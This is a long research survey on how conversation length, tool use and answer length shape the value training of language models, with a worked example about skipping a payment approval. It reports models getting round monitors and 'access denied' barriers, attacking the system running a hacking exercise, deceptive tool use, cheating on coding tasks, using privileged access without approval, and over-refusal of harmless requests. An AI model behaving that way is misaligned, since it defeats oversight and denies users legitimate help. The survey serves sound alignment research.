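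That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described changes made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. It had retrained its default model, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. It also built a test of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them. In a separate set of challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model complied with OpenAI's policy 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because the two sets differ, these results don't show that the model did better in long conversations.

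The GPT-5.1 system card describes OpenAI's typical offline test as a very long conversation in which earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models. A model might fail because the conversation is long or because it imitates the bad replies. Running the same conversation with good replies in the earlier turns would separate these two causes.

Earlier messages in a long conversation can also change how a model should respond. An ordinary question about medicine doses may mean something different if the person mentioned suicide an hour earlier. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reports that it trained ChatGPT to make such connections, and that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Training on isolated messages can teach a model to respond well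 to an explicit warning sign, but it gives the model no practice at connecting a message to earlier ones.

The gains have not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes long simulated conversations in which a difficult user responds to what the model says. In those about self-harm, 81.6% of GPT-5.3 Instant's messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant and 90.1% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in these simulations. Because the scores average over all messages, they don't show whether the failures come late in the conversation, which was the concern in 2025.

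### What builds up over many turns

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for gradual changes in how a model presents itself. They collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on code. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. After hours of debugging, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language.

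A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the model's usual manner. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. They tested one session on 23 models, and 17 of them scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

The change had often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Shuffled material and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be agentic work in general, not a particular session's history. A short exchange reminding the model how to behave usually restored its manner, although results from other inserted exchanges suggested that any reset of tone might help.

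These results suggest that the content of a context can matter more than its length, at least at the lengths tested. The material before each question was about 30,000 characters, far less than the longest padding in Hadeliya and colleagues' experiments. Naming a favourite language is also harmless, so a model could become more talkative about its preferences while remaining just as careful with payments.

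Drift may also depend on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far the model's internal state moves from its usual assistant character in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The state moved furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy and only slightly in those about coding and writing. The small change in coding doesn't necessarily contradict *ContextEcho*, which used real sessions with tools and judged the answers instead of the internal state. The larger change in therapy conversations fits OpenAI's concern about people in distress.

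Values can also shift during a conversation. In *Model vs. User* (2026), a model expressed its values strongly in the first turn, but later expressed them more mildly and moved towards the user's values. A one-turn test could therefore overestimate how firmly a model holds a value. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted significantly from a system prompt's instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the prompt gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. That explanation applies less directly to values in a model's weights, which don't depend on the model's attention to a particular passage.

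### Temptations that nobody mentions

An agent may also find a harmful shortcut that nobody asked it to take. The GPT-6 Astra system card covers three kinds of restriction that an agent might get round, with the models at maximum reasoning effort:

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor blocks an action and tells the model not to try anything similar | 5% | 0% |
| The software shows a barrier, such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
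| A very hard hacking exercise can be solved by attacking the system that runs it | 55.4% | 0% |

The first two rows show how often a model tried to get around the restriction. The last row shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack and whether Astra attacked at all. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much better when a message stated the limit plainly than when it had to infer the limit. The tasks differ in other ways, and OpenAI chose especially difficult problems for the hacking exercise, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that learning to obey stated prohibitions does not fully prepare a model to obey unstated ones.

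Astra's results show that training can carry over to new kinds of temptation. OpenAI built the first two tests after training Astra, and it made no training tasks aimed at the third. However, Astra's training included examples of good judgement in agentic settings and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the improvement is not evidence that training on short chats is enough. OpenAI warns that the model may recognise some tests as tests. In simulated coding work, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

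### Which features cause the trouble

Tools are the best-supported cause. They reduce refusals even when the request stays the same, and Pan and colleagues' padded chats suggest that the extra length is not the cause. The replication of Open Character Training supports this, since most of the persona loss in emails came from the agentic setup. Nawal and colleagues found that written refusals can still influence tool calls, so what a model learns in chat carries over to its actions, but only partly.

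Tool definitions seem to weaken a refusal that the model has already learned. Temptations that the model discovers during a task probably cause a different problem, because they may call for a judgement that training on ordinary refusals didn't teach. That would explain why some short training works very well in the agentic misalignment test. SIGMA's single-turn examples and Anthropic's difficult-advice chats both greatly reduced misconduct there, despite the tools and long inputs. Their subject matter included evading oversight and breaking norms to reach a goal, which is much closer to the email agent's dilemma than a request for a dangerous recipe is.

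The evidence about length alone is less consistent. Very long padding increased refusals in some cases and reduced them in others, and it often damaged the model's abilities, so a developer has to measure the effect for each model. Having many turns in a conversation clearly affects a model's manner, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it can weaken safeguards in emotional conversations. But no study here trained a model only on short chats and then measured its values turn by turn in a long one.

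A tester could use the payment example to separate these causes. The tester would start with a one-line request to skip the second approval, then add one feature at a time: an unused payment tool, a long irrelevant document, or forty ordinary messages about invoices. In the last version, nobody would mention the approval, but the assistant could meet its payment target only by skipping it. If the assistant refuses in the first four versions but sends the money in the last, training on more short refusals is unlikely to help, and the assistant needs training examples in which it has to notice the problem itself.

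## How answer length distorts the training signal

Training examples in which an assistant has to notice a problem for itself are usually long, and so are the best answers to them. A model trained on them may learn to protect a safeguard such as a second approval, or it may just learn to write at length. Nobody can tell which it learned while its answers are long, but only the first helps when a user wants a one-line reply.

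Answer length can distort training if the person or model scoring the answers prefers long ones, or if the formula that turns scores into weight changes counts long and short answers differently.

### Scores that follow length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three helpfulness datasets, grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges, and compared the rewards within each range. On one question-answering dataset, improvement within the ranges made up only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from longer answers. The 2% figure is rough because the answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length, but the share was still only 15% in a more conservative training run. On the other two datasets, the shares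 under standard training were 27% and 53%.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the question-answering dataset, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model.

Answer length also distorted benchmark scores. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the best open models matched proprietary ones on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, but fell well behind after a correction for length. In 2024 AlpacaEval added a length-controlled score, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if both models' answers were equally long.

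Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer and a correct one, both averaging under 200 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with and without the padding. The oldest model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, yet it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models were biased against length and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a padded correct one.

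All five also penalised admissions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. They also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one.

Language models used as judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a bias score of 0.547 for a very small judge and about 0.13 for stronger ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no bias in any of 21 judges, but it tested them with only one scoring guide on one benchmark. A developer therefore has to test the specific judge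 with the instructions it will get.

Scores for values can also vary with answer length. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Gemini models and found that longer answers tended to get higher sycophancy scores. The correlation was 0.55 when the user invoked an authority and 0.51 when the user proposed something unethical. The judge may have reacted to length itself, or the longer answers may have contained more flattery. When users sought praise, the correlation was slightly negative because the most sycophantic answers were short and gushing.

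Answer length may distort harmfulness scores less. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares short stock refusals with longer ones that give reasons, and its judge did not rate the longer ones as safer.

### One preference pair, two lessons

Suppose a developer collects preference pairs for the request "Get this supplier payment through without the second approval". The first pair below is typical, because explaining a refusal takes more words than giving bad advice.

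| Pair | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long winner | "I'd keep the second approval, because it stops one person from sending money out unchecked. If the supplier is waiting, I can draft a note asking the approver to look at it today." (33 words) | "Leave the ticket field blank and mark it urgent." (9 words) |
| Matched length | The same 33 words | "Leave the ticket field blank and mark the payment urgent. Urgent payments usually go out before anyone checks the tickets, so the supplier should have the money by tomorrow morning without further questions." (33 words) |
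| Short winner | "It needs the second approval. Shall I ask for it?" (10 words) | The same 33 words of bad advice |

Now suppose a reward model scores answers with

r = a·v + b·n

where v is 1 if the answer respects the approval and 0 if it does not, n is the number of words, and a and b are what the reward model learns. To rank each pair correctly, it needs:

- a + 24b > 0 for the long winner
- a > 0 for the matched pair
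- a > 23b for the short winner

The long winner alone allows a = 0 with any positive b, which describes a reward model that scores long answers higher and gives approvals no weight. The matched pair rules out a = 0 but places no limit on b, so a reward model that already favored long answers could continue to do so and still rank the pair correctly. To rank the short winner first, respect for the approval must raise the score more than the other answer's extra length does.

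A dataset in which the preferred answer is always short would teach the opposite mistake, which some newer reward models make. The developer therefore needs all three kinds of pair. Some pairs should also contain two proper answers to a harmless question, such as how to add a second approver, where the better answer just gives the steps and the worse one adds a lecture on fraud.

Balancing the lengths can reveal how little a reward model had learned apart from length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their question-answering data so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a dataset of conversations, accuracy fell from 80% to 73%, but the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing can therefore lower accuracy without removing much of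 the length bias. These experiments tested helpfulness, and no published work appears to have compared balanced and unbalanced pairs in value training.

### Token counts in supervised fine-tuning

Answer length also affects training when nobody scores the answers. As *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) explains, the standard loss averages over all the tokens the model trains on. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 transcripts with 3,000 such tokens each and 1,000 short replies with 60 each. The short replies are half the examples, but they supply 60,000 of the 3,060,000 tokens, or about 2% of the weight.

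One remedy is to average the loss within each example and then across examples. Another is to divide each example's total loss by the square root of its length, a compromise that *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) uses for a model that handles both text and images.

| Averaging method | Weight of the 1,000 short replies | Weight of one token in a short reply, relative to one in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Over tokens | 2% | 1 |
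| Square root of length | 12% | about 7 |
| Over examples | 50% | 50 |

As the last column shows, averaging over examples makes each token of "It needs the second approval" count 50 times as much as a token in a transcript that explains what approvals are for. If the explanations are what teach the principle, as Anthropic's experiments suggest, this weighting reduces their influence. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* also warns that averaging over examples encourages brevity.

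This imbalance is common. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to read text in images. One kind of short-answer task made up 22.8% of the examples but only 5.2% of the tokens, and another made up 16.1% of the examples but only 2.5% of the tokens. On these tasks, averaging over examples worked better than averaging over tokens.

Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on values, where the 2% figure could overstate the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that a refusal's opening tokens get most of the training because the model still gives them low probability. Many tokens in a long transcript are predictable, so they may change the model little despite their weight in the average.

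How much each example counts in training also depends on how the code forms batches, the groups of examples used for each update. If the code sorts examples by length to save computing time, some batches contain only short replies. When the loss is averaged over the tokens in such a batch, those replies determine the whole update. Before concluding that the model has failed to learn from short examples, a developer can log how much of each update comes from them.

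### Length in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

L = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The implicit reward r measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

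r(y) = β Σ log [ π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. Because r is a sum over tokens, small changes in each token's probability can add up to a large reward for a long answer. With β = 0.1, making every token 5% more probable adds about 0.2 to the reward of a 40-token answer and about 2 to that of a 400-token answer. When the preferred answer is long, the model can widen the reward gap between the two answers by slightly raising the probability of everything about it, including its length.

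In the dialogue data Park and colleagues used, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) offers a partial explanation. During training, pairs with a longer preferred answer had a larger loss than pairs with a shorter one, so DPO's training signal came mainly from pairs that favored longer answers.

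The correction by Park and colleagues adds a term for length:

L = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and α sets the strength of the correction. The plus sign may look wrong, since it seems to credit long winners. But the loss pushes the model only until the expression in brackets is large, and a long winner now starts with part of that distance covered. At the start of training both rewards are zero, and the strength of the push is 1 − σ(α(|y_w| − |y_l|)). With α = 0.01, a pair with a 120-token winner and a 20-token loser gets a push of 0.27, compared with 0.5 under ordinary DPO. If the 20-token answer is the winner, the push is 0.73.

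The corrected models stayed much closer to their original answer length. Their win rates were up to about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those of ordinary DPO models that wrote equally long answers. GPT-4 judged the answers. The developer has to tune α as well as β, and the right value differs between datasets.

Correcting for length might harm value training in another way. If the preferred answer is better because it explains the refusal, the correction weakens the pairs that teach explanation. The dialogue data included comparisons about harmlessness, but Park and colleagues measured overall preference and length, not whether the model behaved safely. Other corrections directly reduce how much the reward depends on length. *RainbowPO* (2024) averages over tokens instead of summing. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence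 of the extra tokens in long answers, and the model's answers became 10% to 40% shorter. Both aim to improve general answer quality.

### Long bad answers in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares them with one another. Answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean R) / std R

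where R is the reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The original method also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so every token gets a push proportional to Aᵢ / |yᵢ|.

Suppose the model writes two bad answers to the payment request, both with an advantage of −1. One gives the workaround in 30 tokens, and the other adds sympathy and caveats, for a total of 300 tokens. Each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.033, while each token of the long one gets −0.0033, a tenth as much. Among good answers, the bias favors short ones, because they get a stronger positive push per token.

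Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of each answer's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. In their mathematics experiments, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall noticeably. They also found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of an older method, PPO, although PPO's published formula does not include it.

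The effect can be small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of ordinary GRPO on school mathematics, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. The effect can also reverse. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a related method called GSPO discards more of the signal from bad answers, so good answers dominate training and the model's answers gradually get shorter.

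*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes the updates noisier. The correction also gives a long answer more total influence than a short one with the same advantage. Averaging over all tokens in a batch does the same, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that this averaging can teach a model to ramble. Training can bias answer length with or without the correction, so a developer should track the lengths of good and bad answers separately during training.

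These results come mostly from mathematics, where a checker can mark the answer. In value training, the reward may depend on length. SIGMA, for example, rewards an answer for the share of written criteria it meets, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Longer answers would keep that advantage even if the division by length were removed.

### Penalising length

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on general requests. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

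| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging. Since reward models already penalise hedges, dropping them is an easy way for a model to shorten its answers. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a value, because a model that overstates its confidence is less honest with its users.

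Shorter answers may also be more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit, where other users had judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Disagreeing takes some explaining, so rewarding brevity could also reward agreement. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

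A correction can also appear to work on a fixed set of answers but fail in use. One published method for correcting reward models cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a benchmark. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models favoured short ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so a model trained on these rewards would learn that bias. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none reported enough to show it had removed one bias without creating another. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers of a model trained on the corrected reward.

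### Asking for a short answer

Asking a model for brevity is a simple way to test whether a value depends on length. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and unreliable posts, such as which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The models were better at rejecting false premises with a neutral system prompt than with one that asked for a brief answer. The difference was significant in 11 of the 17 models and as large as 20%.

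A lack of space cannot fully explain this, because "No country has announced that" is shorter than most wrong answers. The instruction may instead lead a model to give the kind of answer the question calls for. The study tested models from early 2025 and did not examine how their developers had trained them.

Requiring a short reply can also make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its correct answer 59.5% of the time when it could reply freely and 80.1% of the time when the user's objection ended with an instruction to reply with one letter. In every condition, the model was then asked for a final answer as a single letter, so the difference came from what it could write before that.

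The position of the instruction also mattered, and its effect differed between models. Moving it from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give way 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B about 8 points less often, although the second change was not significant on its own. A tester should therefore put the word limit in more than one place and check that the model obeyed it. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for brevity shortened large models' answers by 60% but small models' by only 15%.

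If a model stops acting on a value under a word limit, it may have tied that value to long answers, or it may need space to work out what to do. The tester can tell which by allowing a reasoning trace but still limiting the answer to one sentence. If the accounts assistant protects the approval step again, it needed space to reason. If its trace reaches the right conclusion but its answer still gives the workaround, training has probably tied good conduct to long answers, and the examples to add are short answers marked as preferred.

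The opposite symptom is a lecture in reply to a simple question. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures overlong replies to prompts best answered briefly. The paper leaves short refusals and brief corrections of false beliefs to future work. These cases matter most for value training, and a developer would have to write them.

A third sign is that the improvement in scores shrinks when length is held constant. The developer can check this with Singhal and colleagues' method, which here means sorting answers from before and after value training into groups of similar length and averaging the improvement within the groups. If a judge's average score rises from 6 to 7 overall but by only 0.3 within groups, longer answers account for about 70% of the gain.

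That 70% may still have some value, because giving a reason takes words. But Kim and Kim found that a model learned about as much from one sentence of reasons as from a full paragraph, so a good answer seldom needs to be long. Having both models answer in about 40 words makes for a cleaner comparison, because any remaining difference is then unlikely to come from length.

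## Choosing the mix of long and short data

A developer who has accounted for answer length still has to decide what share of the training data should be long and in what order the model should see the long and short examples. No published study appears to have varied that share in value training and then tested the model in both long and short exchanges. The nearest evidence comes from models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, because their developers have to train one model to respond in both ways.

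### Removing the reasoning from refusals only

In *ThinkSafe*, a model generates its own training data by writing a reasoning trace and an answer for each request. The prompt includes an instruction to refuse only if the request is harmful. A safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest with the instruction removed from the prompts.

To test whether the traces matter, the researchers removed them from the refusals but kept them in the answers to harmless requests. The safety score below averages three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

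| Model | Score | Untrained | Refusals with traces | Refusals without traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Safety | 43.7 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Safety | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 67.7 | 67.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Safety | 48.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning | 45.0 | 44.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 74.5 | 77.2 | 57.8 |

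Without the traces, the 7-billion-parameter model lost its entire safety gain, and the 8-billion-parameter one kept about a quarter of it. Qwen3-4B gave more harmful answers than with the traces, and its reasoning score ended nearly 17 points below where it started. The main text reports that the smallest model became slightly safer without the traces, but the appendix says that removing them made both safety and reasoning worse across the Qwen3 family.

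The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupted the models' reasoning, but they did not isolate this cause. The mix also included a trace with every harmless request and never with a harmful one, so the model had to classify a request before writing anything. If it mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would begin a trace, and in training every trace had led to a helpful answer. Models in the Tsinghua study of empty traces failed in this way. To avoid this problem, developers need to include both harmful and harmless requests in each format.

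### How hybrid models learn two modes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team turned a model that already reasoned well into a hybrid model, which has one mode with reasoning traces and one without. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without traces. To avoid damaging its reasoning, they had the model itself write the examples with traces and kept the good ones. The other examples had an empty trace followed by a direct answer. A marker in the user's message or the system prompt indicated which mode to use.

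According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), only the largest Qwen3 models went through this stage, and the smaller ones learned both modes from them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists the stages in order: long reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, the mixture of modes, and general reinforcement learning. It also mentions a later Qwen3 model without a switch between modes.

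The right proportions are hard to find. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the ratio of reasoning to non-reasoning data differs between hybrid models and can critically affect whether they switch modes properly. To avoid an extensive search, the A.X K1 team fine-tuned one model for reasoning and another for ordinary instructions, took a weighted average of their parameters, and trained the resulting model on answers in both modes.

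*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* tests several of these choices separately, using mathematics data. The goal was a model that answers briefly with thinking off without losing accuracy. More data helped, as did a moderately larger share of examples without reasoning traces. Training on reasoning first and the mixture second made answers shorter than training on everything at once. With 20,000 examples, models trained in two stages averaged 870 tokens per answer with thinking off on one mathematics test, compared with 2,214 when the researchers shuffled all the data together. Using different questions for the two modes also shortened the answers, with almost no change in accuracy.

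Shortening answers can make them less accurate, and a single test may not show it. The final recipe cut the average answer on that mathematics test from 1,086 to 586 tokens, and accuracy stayed at about 63%. On a broader set of science and mathematics questions, it cut the average from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. The reasoning that had leaked into the longer answers had probably helped the model get some of those questions right.

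Values could depend in the same way on reasoning that leaks into the answer, since the SIGMA models had room to reason in their answers with thinking off. If a developer later changes the mix to shorten those answers, the model might behave worse even though its value training is the same. The developer should repeat the thinking-off tests after such a change.

These recipes aim at ability and control. Outside researchers have since compared the safety of the two modes in ten hybrid models (*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, 2026). Thinking usually helped against attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful response, but had mixed effects against attacks that add text to the prompt. In the same study, teaching a model to reason by simple distillation made it less safe in both modes. The order of training therefore matters for values as well, because value training done before such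 a step may not survive it.

### Training both modes on the same requests

*One Model, Two Modes* comes closest to an experiment on mixing long and short data in value training. The researchers used DuoAlign, their training method, on three hybrid models that read images. The 4,000 training examples were 1,500 harmful requests, 1,500 harmless ones, and a remainder of visual mathematics problems and general instructions. For each request, the model wrote four responses with thinking on and four with thinking off, so both modes were trained on the same material in equal amounts.

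A safe answer to a harmful request earned a reward of 0.6 and an unsafe one −1. In ordinary GRPO, if all four responses with thinking on are unsafe, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from them. When the other mode does better on the same request, DuoAlign therefore adds a second comparison:

A = (r − μ_on) / σ + 0.5 · (r − μ_off) / σ

Here r is the reward for a response with thinking on, μ_on and μ_off are the average rewards in the two modes, and σ is the standard deviation of all eight rewards. If the four responses with thinking on each score −1 and the other four 0.6, σ is 0.8. The first term is zero and the second is 0.5 × (−1.6) / 0.8 = −1, so training now pushes the model away from the unsafe responses.

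DuoAlign also gives the weaker mode a larger part of each update. Both modes have a weight of 0.7 when they perform equally well. As the gap in performance grows, the weaker mode's weight rises towards 0.9 and the stronger mode's falls towards 0.5. The balance changes during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess it in advance.

The next table gives results on a difficult safety benchmark and a test of over-refusal. The weaker-mode score combines safe handling of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones, and is reported for whichever mode did worse. The gap is the difference between the modes' rates of unsafe answers, in percentage points.

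| Model | Weaker-mode score, before and after | Gap between modes, before and after | Harmless requests answered in both modes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.5, 81.3 | 19.7, 2.8 | 86.5%, 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3, 81.0 | 21.8, 3.8 | 83.9%, 76.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.0, 79.3 | 14.3, 3.1 | 83.0%, 76.6% |

In further runs on Qwen3.5-4B, adding examples of the second mode did very little until the training also compared the two modes with each other. Training only with thinking on scored 78.3 in the weaker mode, which gave nearly four fifths of the full method's improvement. Training both modes but comparing responses only within each mode scored 78.4. Putting all eight responses into one group raised the score to 81.1, and the full method scored 83.0. These runs cover one model, and it is unclear from the score which mode was weaker in each run.

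A small gap between modes is not enough on its own. One of the rival fine-tuning methods narrowed the gap in Qwen3.5-4B to 1.3 points, less than DuoAlign did, but the model became consistent largely by refusing, and afterwards it answered only 24.5% of the harmless requests in both modes.

These three models started out less safe with thinking on, while SIGMA's trained email agents were less safe with it off. So the developer has to measure which mode is weaker before deciding which needs more data.

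### A small share of the training

A small share of value data can have broad effects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) used conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, set in 12 domains, such as health and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard data made up the other 95%. A comparison model was trained on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing.

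The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

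The conversations alone did not produce these gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked. The developer therefore has to decide what to reward as well as how many examples to include.

Some tests used contexts very different from the training. The researchers had not rewarded good conduct in tool use, yet the rate of deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. This suggests that values trained in conversations partly carry over to tool use, although most of the deception remained.

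The training also made the model harder to steer toward bad behavior. When the researchers told both models to play a medical adviser who gives bad advice, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to a prompt that asked for careful medical advice. The trained model was also less affected by fine-tuning on harmful medical answers, but the comparison model in that test had not been through any of this reinforcement learning, so the trait data may not be the reason.

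The model refused more often, including in everyday chats, where the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. It still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions both models answered, so refusals don't explain the gains.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did not report results separately for long and short contexts. Two of the 15 traits concern brevity: one is giving practical value in a short space, and the other includes condensing help into a form the user can act on. Neither was among the seven traits in the researchers' own test, so the results don't show whether truthfulness or caution persisted in very short answers. The researchers also tried only one share, 5%, which was enough to have an effect, but 1% might work as well and 20% might work better.

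### Lessons from long-document training

Developers who train models to read long documents also have to decide what makes a long example useful. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined seven datasets of questions and answers about long texts and traced which passages each answer relied on. On average, the answers drew on only 12% of a document's sections. When a document was ten times as long, its answer used only about 40% more of it. In 43% of the examples, the answer had no written intermediate reasoning.

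Chen and colleagues then built training sets whose answers used more passages and reasoned in more steps. Models trained on these sets beat those trained on the strongest earlier dataset by 2.2 to 4.7 points on average across six long-context tests. They did as well on short inputs as models trained on the earlier datasets. Part of the gain came from better generation and checking. With those held constant, selecting for more passages and more steps added 1.16 points.

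Value training can have the same defect. If forty messages about invoices precede a payment request but only the last one affects the right answer, the example teaches the model nothing about using a long history. A better example might mention the finance director's waiver in the twelfth message and a limit on its amount in the thirtieth. The developer can test examples by deleting the earlier messages and checking whether the right answer changes. If it never does, much of the "long" data is effectively short.

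The analogy stops there, because a long document usually helps a reader answer questions about it, whereas a long working history can contain reasons to abandon a value, such as a payment target or an impatient colleague. A model trained on short requests may never have had to resist them. Ability and refusal also changed separately in the padding experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues. A mix that preserves reading skill at both lengths may therefore fail to preserve values.

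### A procedure for choosing the share

The following procedure finds a mix by experiment:

1. Write each scenario in a long and a short version that share the decisive facts and call for the same verdict.
2. Give each scenario a near-twin in which one changed fact makes the request harmless, again in both lengths. Neither length nor format should predict the verdict.
3. Vary the system prompts and the unused tools in both versions, so that no single cue marks the cases that call for care.
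4. Train four copies of the model, with short answers making up 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training tokens and the total the same each time. If documents about the principles are part of the plan, train on those before making the copies.
5. Test every copy in both contexts on new scenarios, with thinking on and off if users can choose.
6. Reject any mix that exceeds a fixed limit on over-refusal in either context. Of those left, take the one whose worse score is highest.

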